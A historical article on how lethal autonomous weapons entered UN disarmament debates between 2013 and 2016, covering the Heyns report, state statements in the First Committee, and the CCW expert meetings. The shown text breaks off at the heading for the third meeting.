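# Early statements on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee, 2013 to 2016

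## How autonomous weapons reached the UN's disarmament debates

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments first debated them at the United Nations in May 2013, when they were called lethal autonomous robotics (LARs). Over the next three and a half years, governments took the subject from a human rights body to the General Assembly's First Committee in New York, and to a formal expert group under an arms treaty in Geneva. No state had deployed a fully autonomous lethal robot when the discussion began, so the early statements concern possible future weapons. Much of the early disagreement was about which part of the UN should deal with the subject.

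### The First Committee and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The First Committee, one of the General Assembly's six main committees, handles disarmament and international security. It meets each October for four to five weeks, and all 193 UN members can take part. Delegations first hold a general debate on disarmament as a whole. They then hold a thematic debate, in which the chair calls speakers by subject under seven "clusters", including nuclear weapons, outer space and conventional weapons. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 14th meeting* (2012), for example, the chair was working through the remaining speakers on outer space, the third cluster. Autonomous weapons belong under conventional weapons, but delegations may also raise them in the general debate.

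A statement at either stage puts a government's position on record. The record is unusually full because the First Committee is the only main committee entitled to verbatim minutes. Statements are not binding, even on the governments that make them. The committee can also vote on draft resolutions and send them to the full Assembly, but on disarmament these are recommendations to states. Delegations speak there to show their positions and find out who agrees with them.

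Treaties are negotiated outside the First Committee, in forums such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed in 1980. UNA-UK's *UN discussions on killer robots gather pace* (2013) describes the CCW as a treaty for developing new rules on weapons "that pose particular concerns for humanity". The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. More than 110 states had joined by 2013, well short of the UN's full membership.

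The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Governments that oppose a ban can therefore join the talks at little risk, and those that want one must win over the states most likely to build the weapon. Supporters of a ban nevertheless had a precedent in Protocol IV, on blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, pointed to it in the First Committee that October. According to its *More states speak out at UN* (2013), the coalition called the protocol an example of a ban adopted before anyone had developed or used the weapon.

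### Mentions before 2013

UN officials and experts had written about the subject years before governments debated it. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, quoted a 1998 report by the Secretary-General on science, technology and disarmament. The 1998 report included a warning that more capable autonomous vehicles might let nations wage war without being constrained by their people's reaction to the deaths. In 2010 Philip Alston, the previous special rapporteur, called for an expert group to examine whether robotic technology could comply with human rights law and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

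The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, dates its first public expression of concern about autonomous weapons to 2011 (ICRC, 2022). In September of that year it held a round table where participants considered robots alongside cyber and remote-controlled weapons (ICRC, *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*). It is uncertain whether the ICRC raised the concern in the First Committee before 2013. Its general-debate statement there in October 2012, *Weapons* (ICRC, 2012), opened with nuclear weapons.

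According to UNA-UK, states first publicly mentioned autonomous weapons in the First Committee at its 2013 session. UNA-UK belonged to the campaign and had some interest in presenting the subject as new. Its dating is plausible, but a state could have made an isolated remark earlier.

### The Heyns report

Christof Heyns was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. His report, document A/HRC/23/47, is dated 9 April 2013. The UN posted it online on 26 April, three days after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London.

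Heyns defined LARs as robotic weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. He noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, a leading critic of the weapons, both used this definition. It excluded armed drones, because a person decides when they fire. Machines that a human supervises and can override were harder to classify. Such a machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically examine, so the power to override it may be only nominal. Heyns counted these systems as LARs in effect. He also distinguished autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings. An autonomous weapon would have to operate outside such settings, where its behaviour might be impossible to predict.

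He set out the arguments for the weapons. Humans have become too slow for parts of modern combat, and a remotely piloted aircraft is useless once its communication link fails. Robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, or commit rape. A soldier unsure whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot to stay alive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. It could also leave a digital trail for investigators. Defenders of the technology added that robots should be compared with soldiers' actual conduct, which is not always good, and that states might have a duty to use machines if they did better.

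Heyns set this against two rules of IHL. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and a robot might fail to detect that a fighter is wounded or surrendering. Proportionality requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and lawyers explain that rule through ideas such as common sense and good faith, which nobody knew how to program. He thought a system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might be able to comply, but one that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not.

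Responsibility would also be hard to assign. A commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known of them, but he may not understand a weapon's programming well enough for that test to work. So many people are involved in manufacturing that probably none of them understands how all the parts interact, and victims would have to sue from abroad. Heyns suggested solutions such as assigning responsibility in advance or requiring recordings of every lethal use. If none worked, he thought the weapon should be considered unlawful.

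He also feared that states would go to war more readily once their own soldiers ran no risk. More frequent conflicts could raise the total number of deaths even if each conflict killed fewer people. Critics reply that this argument would also condemn smart bombs. He answered that reducing the risk to one side differs from removing it altogether, and that a conflict in which one side runs no risk may no longer be "war".

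Unlike these objections, the one Heyns called overriding does not depend even partly on how well the machines perform or how lawyers adapt the rules. He argued that even if LARs obeyed IHL and saved lives on average, it might still be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters, because a human being ought to make that decision and take moral responsibility for it. He left the question open but placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons.

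He argued that little is known about a technology's dangers before it exists, and that vested interests may prevent control afterwards. He therefore asked the Human Rights Council to urge every government to declare a national moratorium on LARs until states had agreed an international framework. At a minimum, governments would stop building, testing, buying, transferring, deploying and using the weapons. He did not include research in this list, and elsewhere in the report he acknowledged the importance of scientific freedom. He also wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel of lawyers, roboticists, military specialists, ethicists and others, which would report within a year. In the meantime, he wanted states to be more open about their legal reviews of new weapons. He praised the United States for a 2012 Defense Department directive that barred development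 of such weapons unless officials followed set approval procedures, and described it as a form of moratorium.

### The Human Rights Council debate of 30 May 2013

The Council's debate took place on 30 May 2013, a day later than Human Rights Watch had announced in its 28 May press release, *US Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013). The date comes from the transcripts in Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and she and her colleagues transcribed the statements word for word from the UN's webcast. Heyns opened by asking for a "collective pause worldwide", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

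Accounts also differ on how many states spoke about the weapons. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by Article 36, a British member of the coalition, gives 24. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) gives 20 and names them. Wareham wrote of two dozen, and her list of speakers explains the difference. It has 24 entries before the UN's own disarmament office, but one is the European Union, and Pakistan appears twice, once for itself and once for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC). Two more are Iraq and Uganda, which spoke on other matters, as the official summary by UN Geneva (2013) confirms, so 20 states remain. Even that count is slightly high, since Sweden thanked Heyns for his report and discussed a future resolution on executions but did not comment on autonomous weapons.

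Only Pakistan, speaking for itself, asked for a ban. It argued that national moratoria did not go far enough, cited the protocol on blinding lasers, and said that experience with drones showed how hard it is to restrict a weapon once states have it. Speaking for the OIC, Pakistan more cautiously asked Heyns whether moratoria would suffice or whether states should begin an international process towards a ban. Sierra Leone and Cuba endorsed the moratorium, though Cuba's endorsement is not in its written text. Algeria asked what further measures might accompany a moratorium. UN Geneva wrote in its summary that "several delegations" recommended a ban, which overstates what is in the transcripts.

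The United Kingdom resisted most openly. It considered existing international law sufficient and had no plans to support an international ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Article 36 both reported that the country also rejected a moratorium, but its statement as delivered addressed only a ban.

The United States welcomed further discussion and accepted that the weapons might raise important legal and ethical issues, but it denied that they were entirely new. Its Aegis and Patriot missile defences had for decades been able to run autonomously under human supervision, and it said they therefore met the report's basic definition. If supervised systems count as LARs, a moratorium on use would affect weapons that several armies already have in service.

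The speakers also disagreed about drones. Cuba and Iran treated American drone strikes as part of the same problem as autonomous weapons, and Iran said Heyns should have condemned them. Britain and the United States insisted that human operators control drones and that the two subjects should be discussed separately. China said little beyond calling for more study of a highly complex issue. Russia warned that autonomous weapons could significantly undermine the international legal order, a stronger statement than either Britain or the United States made that day.

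On the choice of forum, opposition to the Council came mainly from Western governments:

- The European Union wanted the debate in the UN's arms control bodies. Austria agreed, although it found the idea of an expert panel interesting.
- Britain said that other forums had more suitable mandates.
- The United States wanted a forum centred on IHL, with the participation of states that had or were considering autonomous capabilities.
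- France named the CCW, where it expected to find the necessary legal, technical and military expertise, and questioned the need for Heyns's panel. It added that it neither possessed nor intended to acquire such weapons.
- Brazil also named the CCW, as a possible place for a future treaty regime, but wanted the Council to continue its own work and supported the panel.

Switzerland and Sierra Leone supported the panel as well. No state opposed further discussion.

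A move to the CCW would bring in military expertise but narrow the subject, because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict. Heyns had warned that governments might use LARs against demonstrators or domestic opponents, where human rights law sets stricter limits on killing than IHL does. Russia's question during the debate about non-combat uses had no obvious place in a forum on the law of war.

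### The Advisory Board report

The Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also took up the subject in 2013. Its 15 appointed members served in a personal capacity, though several held government posts, including in the American, Chinese and Russian foreign ministries. At their first session of the year, in New York from 27 February to 1 March, they talked mostly about drones and had trouble settling on any one aspect. A smaller group worked on the topic between sessions, and the full Board returned to it in Geneva in late June, a month after the Human Rights Council debate.

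The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013), dated 26 July, records that the members had by then separated armed drones from fully autonomous weapons. They agreed that armed drones, which a human operator controls in real time, mainly raised questions about respect for existing law. Fully autonomous weapons might need disarmament measures of their own. Some members favoured prohibiting technologies that nobody had yet developed for military purposes, again with blinding lasers as an example, but the Board did not recommend a ban. It advised the Secretary-General to consider commissioning a comprehensive study, and then to promote work in an existing forum "such as" the CCW or in a new intergovernmental dialogue. That work might lead to a code of conduct or a road map.

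The Board had named the same treaty as France and Brazil, and Switzerland cited the Board's report in the First Committee that October. The Board's advice on a forum had quicker results than its advice on a study. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General*, the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, thanked the Board in March 2014 for its influence on the decision to begin CCW talks. Two days later, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told its members that the study was still their most important recommendation, but nobody had yet confirmed that it would go ahead.

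## What states said in October 2013

The First Committee began its general debate on 7 October 2013, a little over four months after the Human Rights Council discussed the Heyns report. Most delegations spoke mainly about nuclear weapons, the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the new Arms Trade Treaty. Those that mentioned autonomous weapons usually did so in a few sentences. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 19 such statements from 16 states. In the table, an asterisk marks a state that had not spoken publicly on the subject before.

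| Date | Debate | States that raised autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | General | Egypt, France |
| 14 or 15 October | General | Austria |
| 16 October | General | Pakistan |
| 29 October | Conventional weapons | Costa Rica\*, Ecuador\*, Greece\*, Ireland\*, Japan\*, Netherlands\*, Pakistan, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| 30 October | Conventional weapons | Austria, France, India\*, New Zealand\*, South Africa\* |

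### The session in order

No state appears to have raised the subject on the first day, 7 October. The UN's press summary of that meeting, *High Representative for Disarmament Affairs Hopes First Committee Can ‘Meet Rising Tide* (2013), refers to it only in a background note on the Advisory Board's report, which mentions the possible dangers of weapon systems "determined by machine algorithms". A state could still have raised it briefly, because the UN's press summaries are not official records and omit a good deal. The summary for 30 October, *Nothing ‘Conventional’ about Conventional Weapons, First Committee Told* (2013), leaves out everything that France, India, New Zealand and South Africa said about autonomous weapons.

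France and Egypt spoke the next day. France wanted talks in a suitable disarmament forum. Its ambassador told the committee that he was shortening his written text, but the Russian edition of the verbatim record, the United Nations' *Первый комитет, 4-е заседание* (2013), confirms that he delivered the passage about talks aloud. Egypt warned that technology "should not overtake humanity".

Austria probably spoke on 14 October, though the Campaign gives the date as the 15th. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists Austria under the 14th and shows no meeting on the 15th in *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013). The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, also lists a press release for the 14th and none for the 15th in *First Committee Press Releases, Draft Resolutions, Statements, Secretary-General’s Reports, and Side Events* (2013). Pakistan spoke on 16 October, near the end of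 the general debate.

Two side events on 21 and 22 October gave delegations a longer introduction to the subject before the committee began its debate on conventional weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York*, at least 19 states attended one or both. At the first, which the campaign held, the academic Noel Sharkey presented a call, signed by 272 scientists in 37 countries, for humans to keep control of targeting decisions. Richard Moyes of Article 36 suggested studying existing weapons to work out what "meaningful" or "adequate" human control would be. Egypt read out its First Committee statement again. At the second event, which the UN's disarmament research institute held, Heyns said that no single forum could deal with the whole subject.

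India, Ireland, Japan and the Netherlands attended at least one briefing and made their first public statements on the subject about a week later. The briefings may have encouraged them to speak, but eight other states that attended, including Canada, Germany and South Korea, are not among the 16 that spoke.

Ten states raised lethal autonomous weapons on 29 October. The UN's summary, *First Committee Speakers Greet Arms Trade Treaty as 'Epoch-Making' Achievement* (2013), has a second headline describing delegates as "troubled" by a trend towards autonomy in robotic weapons. The phrase closely follows Costa Rica's statement. Ecuador and Pakistan were also clearly worried, but the headline overstates how troubled the other seven were. Ireland set out the legal principles that should apply, and the remaining six mostly discussed where states should hold talks and what the talks should cover.

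Five states spoke on 30 October. Austria and France largely repeated what they had said in the general debate, and India, New Zealand and South Africa commented for the first time.

### The Campaign's count

The Campaign's count of 16 states covers statements up to 31 October. The Campaign warned that more states may have spoken, because some statements were not online. It said that 30 states had spoken publicly since the Human Rights Council debate in May. That total is hard to reconcile with its May count of 20 states, since 20 plus the nine newcomers makes 29.

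The 16 were also a different group from the states that had spoken in May. Cuba and Sierra Leone, which had endorsed a moratorium, were not among them, nor were Brazil, China and Russia. Cuba and China both took part in the conventional weapons debate on 29 October, but neither mentions autonomous weapons in the UN's summary. Several newcomers were mainly interested in starting talks. The number of governments on record therefore grew by nearly half, but support for a moratorium or a ban did not grow in proportion.

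The count is best read as a measure of attention, because it treats a state that asked for restrictions the same as one that only looked forward to a discussion.

### What the critics asked for

Egypt wanted regulations in place before any state developed or deployed LARs. It said the weapons raised many questions about IHL and the ethics of warfare that needed full answers. Taken literally, its demand would have stopped development until states had agreed on rules, much as Heyns's moratorium would. But Egypt did not ask for a moratorium in its First Committee statement. It also did not say what the rules should contain, so either a total prohibition or limits on use could have satisfied it.

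Costa Rica's position was the closest to Heyns's. It wanted an international dialogue to begin soon, but it called on states only to "consider" national moratoria on developing, producing and using LARs and to discuss an eventual prohibition. No other state in the Campaign's extracts mentioned a moratorium or a prohibition.

Costa Rica also asked whether the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report arms transfers, covered unmanned ground vehicles and ships. The register already covered unmanned aircraft under the headings for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. An answer to the question would have helped governments follow the trade in machines that might later become autonomous, without first agreeing on a definition of autonomy.

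Pakistan made the longest argument against LARs, which it described as robots that would choose and fire on "pre-programmed targets" without any human intervention. It said they fundamentally challenged the protection of civilians and the "affixation of responsibility", by which it meant deciding who is responsible for a killing. On 29 October it added that they could change traditional warfare in unimaginable ways.

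Pakistan also appealed to the self-interest of the states with the most advanced weapons. It argued that their lead would not last, because the technology would spread and they would become vulnerable to it. The argument is aimed at governments that might not accept the humanitarian case. Its weakness is that a government that expects its rivals to acquire the weapons anyway may want to have them first.

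Pakistan was less clear about what it wanted done. In May it had asked for a ban. On 16 October it asked for international regulation of the development and use of both drones and LARs, as the ninth in a list of proposals for global security, and acknowledged that consensus would be difficult. On 29 October it said that states must curtail production "forthwith under an international regime". That sounds closer to a ban, but the sentence is about weapons that states "currently possess and use", which must include drones, since no state had deployed a fully autonomous lethal robot. Pakistan later returned to an explicit call for a ban.

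Austria and Ireland based their statements on law. Austria said that fully autonomous weapons might become available in the "not too distant future" and called for urgent work in the relevant UN forums to ensure that nobody used them in ways that broke the rules of distinction and proportionality. Unlike Egypt and Costa Rica, Austria did not ask states to hold back development, and its wording leaves open the possibility that some uses would be lawful.

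Ireland said that the principles behind the Arms Trade Treaty must also apply to future weapons, including fully autonomous ones. It named both international humanitarian law and human rights, including women's rights, so the principles would also cover police use of such weapons, which the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was likely to leave out. Ireland asked for debate but did not propose new rules.

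Ecuador objected to technologies that remove human participation and responsibility from decision-making, and called for an urgent discussion. The Campaign's English version of the statement is a Google translation, so its exact wording is not very reliable. The UN's summary supports the general sense. In it, Ecuador calls for further debate on drones and LARs and says they raise serious ethical questions.

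India, New Zealand and South Africa said much less than these critics, and none of the three called for any restriction. India saw a need to better understand the humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons and reaffirmed its commitment to the CCW. New Zealand cited the weapons as one more reason for governments and civil society to keep working together on humanitarian principles. South Africa, at the end of a passage about hazardous substances in conventional weapons, said it would support further discussions on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", nearly the same term that soon replaced LARs in diplomatic use.

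### The link with armed drones

Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Pakistan discussed autonomous weapons together with armed drones. Costa Rica explained the connection most clearly, saying it expected greater autonomy to worsen many of the existing problems with drones. Ecuador spoke first about the number of civilians killed in drone attacks, then about the danger of taking people out of the decision altogether. Austria presented both kinds of weapon as examples of rapid change in arms technology, and said on 30 October that drones were causing "far too many" civilian deaths.

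Drones were the more pressing problem for Pakistan, where the United States had been carrying out drone strikes for years. On 29 October Pakistan demanded an immediate end to the use of drones, especially outside battlefields, but asked for international bodies to address the development of LARs.

Comparing autonomous weapons to drones gave critics evidence they otherwise lacked. Nobody could point to a victim of a fully autonomous weapon, but drone use had already led to disputes about civilian deaths, secrecy and responsibility. Drones had also spread quickly once a few states had shown they were useful.

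There were also good reasons to discuss autonomous weapons separately from armed drones, as the Advisory Board had done that summer. Existing law can hold a drone's operator responsible. Britain and the United States, which used armed drones, had also insisted in May on a separate discussion and were unlikely to join talks that could restrict weapons they relied on. A narrower discussion could include both countries, but it would leave out drones, which were already killing people. The Holy See objected to this omission in Geneva the following year.

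### The Holy See in New York and Geneva

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is an observer in the General Assembly. It made one of the fullest moral arguments against autonomous weapons in these years, but did so at CCW meetings in Geneva.

The Holy See's 2013 First Committee statement, *First Committee of the 68th Session of the General Assembly* (Chullikatt, 2013), was about chemical and nuclear weapons and military spending rather than autonomous weapons. The Vatican dates the text 26 October, a Saturday, but the UN's summary of the nuclear weapons debate, *‘Globalization of Indifference’ No Option, Says Speaker* (2013), shows that Chullikatt delivered it on 22 October. Neither Reaching Critical Will nor the UN's disarmament office lists any other statement by the Holy See that session.

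Three weeks later, on 14 November, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the annual CCW meeting that the most critical problem was that pre-programmed machines cannot make moral judgments over life and death (Tomasi 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*). He argued that a machine relies on its programming, whereas a person has an innate capacity to tell right from wrong. He supported the French chair's proposal for talks on autonomous weapons.

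Most of the speech was about drones, and it shows that he did not think having a human operator was enough. He thought operators needed training, good information and enough time to make an ethical decision, and he doubted that they always had them. He also feared that low risk to one side would make war more attractive. These concerns also apply to supervised autonomous weapons if the supervisor has only moments to intervene.

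Tomasi developed the argument at the first CCW expert meeting, in a speech of 13 May 2014 published in full in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). He said that machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, even if they complied with IHL. Some researchers had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a weapon within the laws of war. Tomasi said that even if this worked, it would not be sufficient, because the decision would still lack meaningful human involvement. Heyns had raised the same possibility a year earlier but left the question open.

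Part of Tomasi's case depends on how soldiers behave. He said that human beings have a natural aversion to killing, which can lead to acts of compassion even in war, and that nobody can program this into a machine. He admitted that people apply such qualities imperfectly. If machines proved less cruel than soldiers on average, as defenders of the weapons suggested, the appeal to compassion would be much weaker. His claim that a person must make the decision would remain. Battlefield statistics will probably not persuade a reader who does not share that claim, in either direction.

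Tomasi also raised practical objections. He said that delegating the decision to a machine would create an "accountability vacuum". Only larger states were likely to develop complex autonomous weapons, but others could then copy them without great difficulty. A government that suffered no casualties would face less opposition at home to going to war. He cited the protocol on blinding lasers and urged states to act before the technology spread. The comparison suggests a pre-emptive ban, although he did not explicitly ask for one in the speech.

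Tomasi returned to the annual CCW meeting in November 2014 and asked governments to renew the mandate for talks and to preserve an official record of them (*Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, 2014). He called a purely military view of the subject "artificially reductive" and wanted states to consider its scientific, legal, cultural, economic, ethical and humanitarian sides. He also complained that the CCW was still not discussing drones. According to Reaching Critical Will, Cuba, Pakistan and Palestine likewise argued that autonomous weapons should not overshadow drones. Tomasi recalled his 2013 speech as exclusively about drones, but it opened with both drones and autonomous weapons.

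The Holy See's general debate statements in New York from 2014 to 2016 do not mention autonomous weapons. In October 2014, Auza (2014), in *Intervention by the Holy See to the U.N. at the General Debate*, spoke mainly about nuclear disarmament and the arms trade. The committee was discussing autonomous weapons at the time, and the UN headlined its summary of one meeting that session *Development of New Warfare Technologies Like ‘Killer Robots’ Raises Concerns*. Auza (2015), in *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza*, listed the weapons on the committee's agenda and included armed drones but not autonomous weapons. Auza (2016), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Bernardito Auza*, called for stronger rules on incendiary weapons, which, like autonomous weapons, are a CCW subject.

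The Holy See's known thematic statements were also on other subjects. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2015* (2015) lists it in the debates on nuclear weapons and outer space but not conventional weapons. In 2016 it spoke on nuclear disarmament on 17 October, and Auza spoke on outer space two days later. The evidence for its silence on autonomous weapons in New York is strong for 2013 but weaker afterwards, because it is less certain that the delegation stayed out of the conventional weapons debates in 2014 and 2016. It remained active in Geneva, where Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič addressed the third expert meeting in April 2016, as Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer* (2016) records. On 24 October 2025 the Holy See (2025) told the First Committee that humans must not surrender life-and-death decisions to machines, and supported negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit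 lethal autonomous weapons.

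## France's proposal and the Geneva expert meetings

In the Human Rights Council in May 2013, France named the CCW as a forum for discussing autonomous weapons. When it raised the subject in the First Committee that October, its disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting the following month. He argued for using the convention in two statements three weeks apart.

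### France's two statements

On 8 October Simon-Michel called the debate on LARs a key one, because it concerned "the place of Man in the decision to use lethal force". He also called it difficult, because the technologies were not fully developed and had civilian as well as military uses. He said that states needed to clarify the terms of the debate in a disarmament forum that combined military, legal and technical expertise with "all the States concerned". He did not name the forum.

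On 30 October, speaking as chair of the coming CCW meeting, he repeated most of this passage but this time ended by saying that the CCW met these criteria. His proposal was already circulating. According to extracts that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published, the Netherlands had endorsed "the proposal of the CCW chair" the day before, and the United States had said it was helping to draft a mandate.

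France's criteria favored the CCW. France asked for a disarmament forum, which excluded the Human Rights Council, and for military and technical expertise, which made the First Committee an unlikely choice because diplomats there mostly read out national positions. The phrase "all the States concerned" is more ambiguous. The CCW met this criterion well if the phrase means the states able to build autonomous weapons, but less well if it also means states where others might use them, since more than 70 UN members had not joined the CCW.

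### Support and its conditions

Six states backed the CCW on 29 October, and the United States set the most conditions. It wanted a forum concerned mainly with IHL, supported an "informal, exploratory discussion", and would take part only "if the mandate is right". It considered the CCW suitable partly because the parties included states that already had or were considering automated or autonomous capabilities in their weapons.

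The United Kingdom welcomed talks without setting conditions and said the subject fell well within the CCW's expert remit. But it had told the Human Rights Council in May that existing law was sufficient, so welcoming talks did not imply support for new rules. The Netherlands supported an informal discussion and said that IHL would guide its judgement of any new weapon. Japan, more tentative, said the CCW "could" be an appropriate venue and wanted to begin with basic elements such as a definition.

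Switzerland asked for a "structured intergovernmental dialogue", which sounds more organised than the exploratory talks the United States had in mind. Greece compared the subject to cluster munitions. It still thought the CCW was the best forum for cluster munitions, because its members included the main producers and users, who could balance military usefulness against humanitarian concerns.

None of the six asked for negotiations on new rules. They agreed on where to hold talks, but most said little about what the talks should produce.

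### The argument over the forum

The main argument for the CCW was that the military powers took part in it. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) pointed out that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council are parties. A ban accepted only by states without advanced weapons would not restrain the governments most likely to build autonomous weapons.

Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons, gave supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons another reason to accept the CCW. At the CCW's own meeting that November, Human Rights Watch proposed a Protocol VI prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, and said its humanitarian effect would be preventive. Protocol IV has held up well. In December 2016 the CCW's parties welcomed the fact that there had been no confirmed use of blinding laser weapons, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

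Protocol IV is a weaker guide to regulating autonomous weapons than it first appears. It bans one recognisable kind of device, the blinding laser weapon, and armies can still use other lasers if they take precautions against blinding people. Autonomy, by contrast, is a capability that engineers can add to missiles, aircraft or ships. The protocol shows that CCW states can agree on an early ban, but they would give up much more by banning autonomous weapons than they did by banning blinding lasers.

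The main objection to using the CCW was its consensus rule, and critics had good evidence from the convention's history. In 1996 its parties could agree only on a weak protocol on landmines, so Canada began a separate process that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. In 2006 they failed to deal effectively with cluster munitions, and Norway began the talks that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions two years later. Greece's example could therefore support the critics just as easily. Wareham nevertheless called the CCW a useful "incubator" for both treaties, because governments had worked on the problems there before some of them began separate talks. A drawback of negotiating outside the CCW was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

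Limited membership was a lesser problem in practice because non-parties could attend and speak, although only parties take the decisions. Of the 14 states that Wareham listed as supporting a ban by April 2016, Egypt had signed the convention but not ratified it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe had done neither.

Critics also feared that human rights questions would be left out of the discussions. Austria and Brazil replied that talks in the CCW should not stop other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting within their own mandates. This position allowed governments with doubts about the CCW to support France's proposal without choosing between forums. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reported that Article 36 and Human Rights Watch also considered the weapons relevant to the Council.

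In February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs made a non-binding recommendation to the Human Rights Council that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Later that year Just Security still described it as an open question whether the Council would resume its consideration of the subject. In principle several forums could work at once, but between 2014 and 2016 governments held their detailed talks in the CCW.

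### The mandate of 15 November 2013

Simon-Michel put forward a draft mandate on Monday 11 November, in the week of the CCW's annual meeting. The draft provided for three days of informal talks on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch asked for five days, and the states agreed on four.

The argument over wording was mostly about which weapons the talks would cover. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, but this also failed. Either change would have made it easier to discuss weapons already in service, such as the missile defences that the United States had mentioned in May. India succeeded in adding the phrase "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the convention, which tied the talks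 more closely to the law of armed conflict.

The parties adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November, less than six months after the Human Rights Council debate. They had agreed to very little:

- one informal meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014
- discussion only, with no power to negotiate or to recommend anything
- a report by the chair to the CCW's next annual meeting
- no commitment to continue after that

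These limits made the mandate easy to accept, and governments that wanted a ban had at least got the subject onto the agenda of a body that could adopt one. Human Rights Watch urged states to return a year later and agree to begin negotiations, but states did not agree to negotiate in 2014, 2015 or 2016.

### The first meeting, May 2014

Simon-Michel chaired the first expert meeting, which 87 countries attended. Sessions covered technical questions, ethics and sociology, IHL, other areas of international law, and military operations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists a debate between Noel Sharkey and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed the "ethical governor" that Tomasi criticised.

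Delegations did not agree on a definition of LAWS. France and the United States thought it too early to write one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A broad definition could include supervised weapons already in service, while a narrow one might exclude every weapon that anyone intended to build. Leaving the term undefined made the talks easier to begin, but two governments could both oppose "LAWS" while having different machines in mind.

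Participants also disagreed about whether existing law was enough. Matthew Waxman, a law professor and former official in the George W. Bush administration, told the Arms Control Association that many states recognised IHL as a "robust framework" for new weapon technologies, even if autonomous weapons posed some challenges. Heyns argued that new legal concepts would be necessary. The two views are partly compatible, since the rules on distinction and proportionality can apply to a weapon without specifying how much a human must do before it fires.

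The idea of meaningful human control was meant to answer that last question. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* describes the need for it as the meeting's main point of common ground. Simon-Michel was more cautious in his report as chair, noting that many delegations thought the idea could be useful. That is well short of agreement on a standard, and the chair's account did not bind any government. He told the press that the debates had been "highly interactive and lively" and that there was real interest in continuing (UN Geneva (2014)).

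### The second meeting, April 2015

In November 2014 the parties agreed to meet again for up to five days, from 13 to 17 April 2015. Human Rights Watch had wanted a meeting of that length from the beginning. The parties left the rest of the mandate almost unchanged, and the experts still could not make recommendations. According to UNODA, the chair was to report "under his or her own responsibility" and reflect the discussions objectively.

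Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany took over as chair, and 90 countries attended. He consulted widely beforehand and circulated a "food-for-thought" paper. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists sessions on technology, the characteristics of LAWS, possible challenges to IHL, "overarching issues", and transparency and the way ahead. Specialists including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged governments to act soon because artificial intelligence was developing rapidly.

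Biontino devoted a session to characteristics, which let delegations compare the features of autonomous weapons without first agreeing where the legal boundary lay. Reaching Critical Will reported that at the CCW's annual meeting that November, delegations were still debating the larger issues of meaningful human control, possible prohibitions and national legal reviews of weapons.

These reviews, like the campaign group Article 36, are named after Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Governments that considered existing law sufficient could cite the reviews as a safeguard already in place.

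The November meeting also changed the mandate. Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided, secured agreement that the third expert meeting could adopt recommendations for the 2016 Review Conference, a larger meeting that the CCW holds about every five years. The experts had to agree on the recommendations by consensus, so each party could veto them at this stage too.

### The third meeting, April 2016

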